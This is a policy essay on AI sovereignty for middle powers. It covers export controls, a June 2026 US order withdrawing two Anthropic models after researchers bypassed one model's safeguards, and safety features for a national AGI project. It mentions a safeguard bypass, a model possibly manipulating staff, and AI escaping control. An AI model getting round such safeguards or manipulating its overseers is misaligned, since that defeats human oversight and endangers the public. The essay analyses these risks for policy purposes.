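| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Singh and Sengupta conclude that neither complete isolation nor full openness is usually best, but the formula doesn't establish this. In two of the five examples, the best choice is one of those extremes. Which examples resemble real countries depends on g, k, λ and p, and they don't estimate these values.

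The model also leaves out much of the conflict it is supposed to describe. Openness does not appear in the formula for S, so in the model a country that buys all its chips abroad has as much control over computing as one that makes them. Building a national AI system also doesn't reduce what a country gains from foreign ones. Sovereignty and openness compete only because α gives more weight to one and less to the other. The model is a useful list of what to weigh, but a government can't use it to work out how much capability it would give up for a given amount of control.

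Singh and Sengupta find that India has a good base in data and computing, has made some progress on norms, and is weak in models. They use a 1987 estimate that each rupee the Indian government raises costs the economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Dividing by an assumed α of 0.7 gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1 that the return on each rupee should exceed. But the sovereignty index, S, has no monetary value, so nobody can apply the threshold until the government decides what a point of sovereignty is worth.

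Their advice for India depends less on the numbers. They recommend adapting existing models for health, farming and welfare programmes rather than chasing a single frontier model. New datasets should come with reserved computing time, so that neither goes unused. India should keep importing chips and working with foreign researchers, but it should run sensitive public services on machines in India and write exit terms into its cloud contracts.

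Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates care more about sovereignty than India does and have more money, so they can build Arabic models and government clouds on a larger scale than India, which would have to ration such projects. According to the formula, their high α should make them less open. Singh and Sengupta still recommend a good deal of openness because safeguards make exposure less harmful, as in the last row of the table. One such safeguard is a security agreement between governments that accompanies Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42.

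### The trilemma

The United Arab Emirates illustrates the trilemma that Song and colleagues see between control, frontier access and policy coherence. It gave up some control by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China, and in return obtained secure access to advanced American computing. A state that wants both control and access may lose coherence. For example, one ministry might fund a national model and press officials to use it while another signs a contract to give every official a foreign one.

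The trilemma describes common difficulties and is not a proof. A government could do fairly well on all three aims if it is rich and well organised, or poorly on all of them if it is badly run. The trilemma is still a useful warning to governments that announce all three at once.

Song and colleagues suggest that a state choose a different approach for each layer. It can control what is too important to leave to others, as Japan does with its own supercomputers. It can steer a market through regulation and public purchasing without owning anything. Or it can depend on foreigners, preferably on terms that let it learn from them, as Brazil tries to do in joint laboratories with China.

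Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists a similar set of options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Chatham House considers alignment reasonable for states with urgent security threats or little technical capacity. Alignment gives the junior partner the most advanced technology quickly, but leaves it with few options if the superpower's priorities change.

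### Paying for protection

Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI from several suppliers and keep somewhat weaker systems of their own in reserve. The right protection depends on what a country fears:

| Risk | Comparison | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or holds back its best version | An annoying software company | Contracts and software that make it easy to change models |
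| The supplier rations computing power | OPEC, the group of oil exporters | Suppliers in several places, and some computing power at home |
| The supplier cuts the country off | Russia | Secure data centres for national security, and a weaker model from a close ally |

The second risk is hard to avoid because a country can't stockpile a model's future answers the way it stockpiles oil. Leicht rejects full self-sufficiency as a response to the third, since a country that ran its whole economy on inefficient domestic AI would be poor even before a crisis. He suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared reserve. In a podcast interview that Reed introduces, Leicht goes further and favours a group of allied democracies building frontier models together.

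Allas would weigh the cost of each protection against the harm it prevents. Suppose a government estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access to foreign models, and a domestic reserve costs $50 million a year. If losing access would do $2 billion of damage to the power grid without the reserve and $500 million with it, the reserve prevents an average of $75 million of damage a year and is worth buying. If the same models only translate tax forms, and the reserve cuts the damage from $100 million to $20 million, it prevents an average of $4 million a year and isn't worth buying.

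Allas is optimistic about substitutes. She cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that a few countries dominate. If Madagascar stopped exporting vanilla, people would use the synthetic kind. Frontier AI is a harder case because only two countries supply it, but older models can still do much of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that even in cyber defence, sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first often don't require a frontier model.

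Forethought, a research group, argues that access to frontier AI may be enough for a country to benefit from it. AI creates value in combination with resources such as factories and skilled workers, most of which are outside the United States, so much of the gain should go to other countries. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly see adoption as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. Forethought suggests hosting data centres for American developers in exchange for guaranteed access. However, a developer's guarantee would not bind the US government.

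### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much capability is worth giving up for control also depends on how the technology develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) base the answer on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World". One or a few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because they stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and American models pull away from Chinese ones. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models, especially those with military uses. A state that depends on American AI may protect itself best by supplying something that American AI needs, as the Netherlands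 does with machines for making advanced chips.

The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Judging by the names, Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large gap. Producer states could still decide which customers get the best models. But governments would have more time to bargain, and a reserve model would take longer to become obsolete.

Transform or Die would then combine fast progress with a small gap. Nearly everyone could get powerful AI, including attackers and foreign competitors, so a country would suffer mainly from adopting it too slowly, and spending years on a national model would be a poor use of time. In Adopt for Advantage, where progress is slow and the gap is small, control would sacrifice the least capability because a country could run a good open-weight model on its own machines. It would gain most by using AI better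 than others do.

Winter-Levy notes that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are connected, because a method that relies on huge amounts of computing power could increase both. Even a small gap doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a future called "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil but only giant companies can afford to produce them. Customers could switch suppliers easily but would have few to choose from.

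Nobody knows which future will arrive, so Winter-Levy looks for policies that would help in several. A strong position in the supply chain is useful in almost all the futures, and most useful in those that are worst for middle powers. A national frontier model looks much less robust. It would help most in Chokepoint World, where it would also be hardest to build.

### When control protects capability

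Customers can no longer use a rented model once its supplier withdraws it, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. National control can therefore be seen as a way to keep capability, and a country that accepts a somewhat weaker model in exchange for control may be better off.

Satellite navigation is the main precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility alone led other powers to build alternatives. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its GLONASS network, and Europe created Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access to AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private firms with obligations to shareholders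 and creditors as well as to their government.

The comparison with Galileo is weaker on cost. Galileo had to match GPS, which improved slowly, so Europe could catch up and keep pace at a fairly steady cost. A European frontier model would fall behind within months unless its builders kept increasing their spending.

If a foreign frontier model is worth 100 to a country and a domestic one 70, relying only on the domestic model is better if the foreign one is unavailable more than 30 per cent of the time. Few people expect to lose access for that long. If the foreign model is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, a country that switches to the domestic one when necessary gets 97 on average, compared with 90 if it has no reserve. The risk of losing access is therefore a good reason to keep a domestic model in reserve, but a poor reason to give up foreign ones.

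Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store a copy of an open-weight model, own enough computers to run it, and practise switching to it. Downloading one in an emergency might not be possible, since the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 also directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

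In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) rejects the idea that Europe should build its industrial AI around American frontier models, because she expects this to deepen Europe's capture by American companies. The simple comparison leaves out this risk because it assumes the foreign model will always be as easy to replace as it is now. A factory that has spent ten years fitting its machines to one company's model might find that its reserve model no longer works with them.

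Trusted control can be a condition for using AI. Brookings expects regulators, insurers and security services to reject Chinese-controlled systems in hospitals, power grids and railways, whatever the price. In those places, a weaker system under trusted control would add more capability than a better one that operators aren't allowed to use.

### Cutting rivals off from chips

Producer states can also use their control to reduce rivals' capability. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips remotely in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered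 in China.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). In May, BIS had reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China. The new rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent from others.

*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. The effect could be smaller if the company gets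 licences or finds other chips, or larger if it also has less computing power for each model.

By reducing China's capability, Washington would also hurt its own allies. Dependent states that hold open-weight models such as Moonshot's in reserve, as insurance against Washington, would have to wait longer for better ones.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials fear that chips sold there may end up in China. It exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters, although exporters must report those sales. A Malaysian company that wants to own an AI data centre therefore has to wait for a licence that an American company building one in Malaysia may not need.

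## The US order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

The November chip rule limits the hardware on which foreigners can build and run AI. Five months earlier, the US government had restricted AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to withhold its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for all customers. The government lifted the order after 18 days. It had used its control over a domestic company in the name of safety, and both its allies and its own citizens lost capability as a result.

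### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

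Bloomberg reported the same day that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also get access, but it had only an offer so far. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not use the model yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on how to make access secure.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

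Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Late on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

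| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with it on who else could have access to Mythos 5.

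### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his first letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reconstructs the government's case from the public account of David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the result could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

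The government had good reason to fear the underlying model. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the National Security Agency had described Mythos 5 entering almost all of the agency's systems within hours. This happened in controlled tests, according to Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. If a member of the public could turn Fable 5 into the equivalent of Mythos 5, so could a hostile state. But the tests were of Mythos 5, so they don't measure how much of its ability the Amazon researchers had unlocked in Fable 5.

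Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked almost nothing new. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

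Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports what the company learned from studying Amazon's report with the government for two weeks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed, as it had not in its first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

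The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. According to CEPA, a Washington research institute, the company says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never received a genuine request to cooperate.

Anthropic has an interest in its version and chose the comparisons itself, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier to check than Sacks's. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This reported agreement makes the government's alarm harder to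 understand, although safeguards can be strong in general and still have one dangerous gap.

One of Anthropic's statements supports the government's case. On 2 June the company wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. The company says that Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. An official who had read only the 2 June statement could reasonably have been suspicious.

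Anthropic objected to the evidence and process behind the order, but did not deny that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outsiders two days before the order.

### How export law came to cover a chatbot

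Export controls usually work through a list of items that need a licence. BIS can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

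Kessler said these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether Commerce had bypassed the consultation and public notice legally required before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

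Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners, as the order did, regardless of their nationality or location.

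Commerce also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. For foreigners inside the United States, it used the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California gives a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule applies to any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person.

The AI equivalent of the chip design is the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Someone who uses Fable 5 never receives them, because the model runs on a server and only its answers are sent back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model. BIS had taken a similar view of other software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. It advised that using a program remotely is not an export if no technology or source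 code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving users access to a model one either.

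Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat dangerous answers as the export. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. This argument fits the government's fear better, but it would not cover harmless uses, such as a French user getting help with a cover letter. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is disputed.

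A control on the weights alone would have had the firmest legal basis. It would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, and Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. The actual order had the same drawback until 26 June.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called that authority novel and uncertain. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion.

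The government therefore still has a power that no court has reviewed, and the threat of using it may be enough to make companies comply. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary review in President Trump's June executive order. On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

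### What users and defenders lost

Most users probably lost little. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, although Legion said in its lawsuit that the model was integral to its platform. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that other models could do most of the same work about as well. GPT-5.5 was not subject to controls, and Anthropic's older models remained available.

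The interruption still exposed a weakness in how governments and companies buy AI. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

The loss was more serious in cyber defence, where the other models were not close substitutes for Mythos 5. Axios reported that the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The size of the loss is hard to judge, partly because the order did not name Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners that could still use the preview would have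 lost only the newer version's improvements.

Foreign defenders also waited longer than American ones. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 only on 10 September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The same article cites an unnamed insider as saying that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either. The order can explain only part of ENISA's wait, because the two sides had not agreed on terms before it and took another ten weeks after it ended.

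### How allied governments responded

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, held from 15 to 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" for American officials to recognise that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek, *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*). He also said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

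Other leaders were milder. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be making a mistake if they did not diversify afterwards, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

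The allies' main joint proposal was to give "trusted partners" abroad access to advanced American models. They were asking for a more reliable supply of American AI rather than a replacement for it.

Macron both pressed Washington for access and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. The promise is the clearest case of a government using the episode to justify a sovereign AI measure. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, also published proposals for European autonomy in *Dependence Day?* (2026).

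The European Commission announced the EU's plan for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres and software on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the plan was not a response to it. The Commission had not settled how to finance the plan, and its proposed rules would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts. The shutdown gave supporters of such plans a better argument, but European governments still disagreed over how much to spend, as Euronews (2026) reported a few days later.

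### The stricter filter

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expects the change to make Fable 5 harder to use for cyber defence.

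Making a filter stricter can add many false alarms because attackers send only a tiny share of all requests. Suppose 100 requests in a million come from attackers. A lenient filter might catch 90 of these and wrongly block 0.5 per cent of the rest, or about 5,000 harmless requests. A stricter one might catch 99 and wrongly block 2 per cent, or about 20,000. The stricter filter stops nine more attacks but blocks about 15,000 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine attacks would have shut down a hospital, but may not be if the attackers could have got the same answers from another model.

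Anthropic also gave the government more influence over later models. It promised earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new bypasses.

It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability. An agreed scale, applied by an independent tester, might have settled the June dispute before anyone switched off a model.

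### Whether the order made anyone safer

The case can look like a success for state control. A company had released a model with dangerous underlying abilities, outsiders found a gap in its safeguards, and the gap was almost closed after two weeks of daily talks with the government. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act voluntarily, the government had to force the repair. The promise of earlier government testing could matter more than the repair, because it also covers future models. The drawbacks were 18 days without the two models and a more frustrating Fable 5.

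But most of these gains came from pressure on Anthropic, not from keeping foreigners away from the models. Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to an older model while it trained the new classifier, and left Fable 5 running for everything else. Nationality was also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. If Anthropic had been able to obey the letter exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team would have lost access.

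Foreign attackers had alternatives as well. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Washington can't switch off Chinese ones. The ban therefore reduced the danger only if a bypassed Fable 5 could do things those models could not, and Anthropic's tests found no such things. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, also argues that the order did not improve safety.

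On the public evidence, the ban probably did little for safety, but the negotiations that followed did some good. That judgement would change if the government showed that the technique unlocked abilities other models lacked.

AI Frontiers suggests that officials may have wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and used export law because it was available. Others suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a review agency, argues that the process was faulty even if the government's technical case was sound.

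There is less evidence that the order drove allies away from American AI. Politicians called for independence, but the funding France promised is small compared with what American companies spend, and most of the EU's plans predated the order. Large buyers change suppliers slowly, so any loss of trust may take years to appear in sales. In the short run, the demand for access was stronger than the call for independence. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

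## Whether state control over developers makes AI safer

In June the US government stopped a company from distributing two finished models. A producer state could go much further and take over the development of frontier AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something close to this in 2024 when it proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The commission wanted to win the race to AGI, but some of the powers a state would gain by taking over development could also make AI safer.

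### What a government can do that a company cannot

Companies choose which tests to run on their models and how much of the results to publish. A government can require tests, send its own experts to run them, and hold back a release until it has the results. It can also help protect models from spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights.

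State control could also reduce competitive pressure. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government that merged the American developers into one project could set a single limit, and no domestic rival could gain an advantage by ignoring it. In Gan's model, a race between fewer labs is less likely to end in catastrophe.

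The government might be able to do this without buying the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, it can compel firms to accept contracts that promote national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use these powers to claim all the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training anywhere else. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

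### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and bases her answer partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She recommends seven features:

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Bring news of dangerous abilities to the project's leaders quickly, and protect employees who dissent |
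| Pauses | Let staff stop training at once, and require evidence of safety before it resumes |
| Board | Give civilian technical experts the legal power to block training or use of a model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the precautions and another estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Follow rival states' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model |
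| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do to speed up AI research |

Technical teams would report every few months, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grew by a set factor. In their own policies, OpenAI sets this factor at two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind at six. A 64-fold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

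Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Even a junior employee could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. The employee would ask a designated colleague to carry out the halt, and that person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour. Increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension, with the board making the final decision.

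The board would also vote at fixed points, such as before training begins and before staff use a new model inside the project. At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear engineers already do this, and American regulators expect them to show that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

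Nobody can yet make a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would probably have to pause. This is the hardest of her conditions to meet, because a government that founded a project to beat China would have to agree in advance to rules that would probably stop it along the way. She warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

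The board would need independence and rare expertise to resist that temptation. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. She suggests that the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a president determined to win could nominate people who shared that aim.

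The features she describes would make a national project safer than one without them. Whether it would also be safer than competing companies depends on how much of the competitive pressure comes from abroad. She does not analyze the danger of concentrating power in a single project.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines that danger as part of a broader case against a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that they make racing a mistake.

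If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rival would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack the data centres before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Better secrecy would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by having spies copy the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

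If an AI system did give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every other army could defeat its own country's army too. Katzke and Futerman think a system could gain such a lead only by improving extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Improvement that fast would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of control.

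Even a project that avoided both dangers could destroy what it was meant to defend. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were carried out quickly and in secret, courts, legislators and voters would have little chance to prevent a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer to hold back if it knew that the other would too. They illustrate it with these values, shown here for one of the two states:

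| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. With these numbers, holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so the state needs to trust its rival only a little.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, the state would do best to race whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which many supporters of a race believe they are in. Katzke and Futerman keep the value of winning low because they think the winner would probably face war, an uncontrollable system or tyranny.

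The strongest reply comes from an example in their own paper. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares about survival would then build it, even though it accepts that the project could end in human extinction.

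An agreement would change that choice only if it cut the chance of China going ahead from 20 per cent to below 10. But the example leaves out the risks of war and of a domestic power grab. If those added more than ten percentage points to the danger of building, holding back would be safer even without an agreement. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the example can't settle whether to race. It does show that the case for holding back depends on being able to check what the other side is doing.

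Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than after June 2026, when the US government withdrew commercial models as a security threat. An inspector might struggle to tell a data centre that serves customers from one that trains a weapon. The verification project that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help with this, and she would place it outside the secret core of the national project so that other countries could take part.

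*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If the argument is right, a state that controls its developers has an important advantage, because it can promise restraint on their behalf. But this control makes AI more dangerous if the state uses it to race other countries.

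### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may also want to use AI in ways its developer considers unsafe. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

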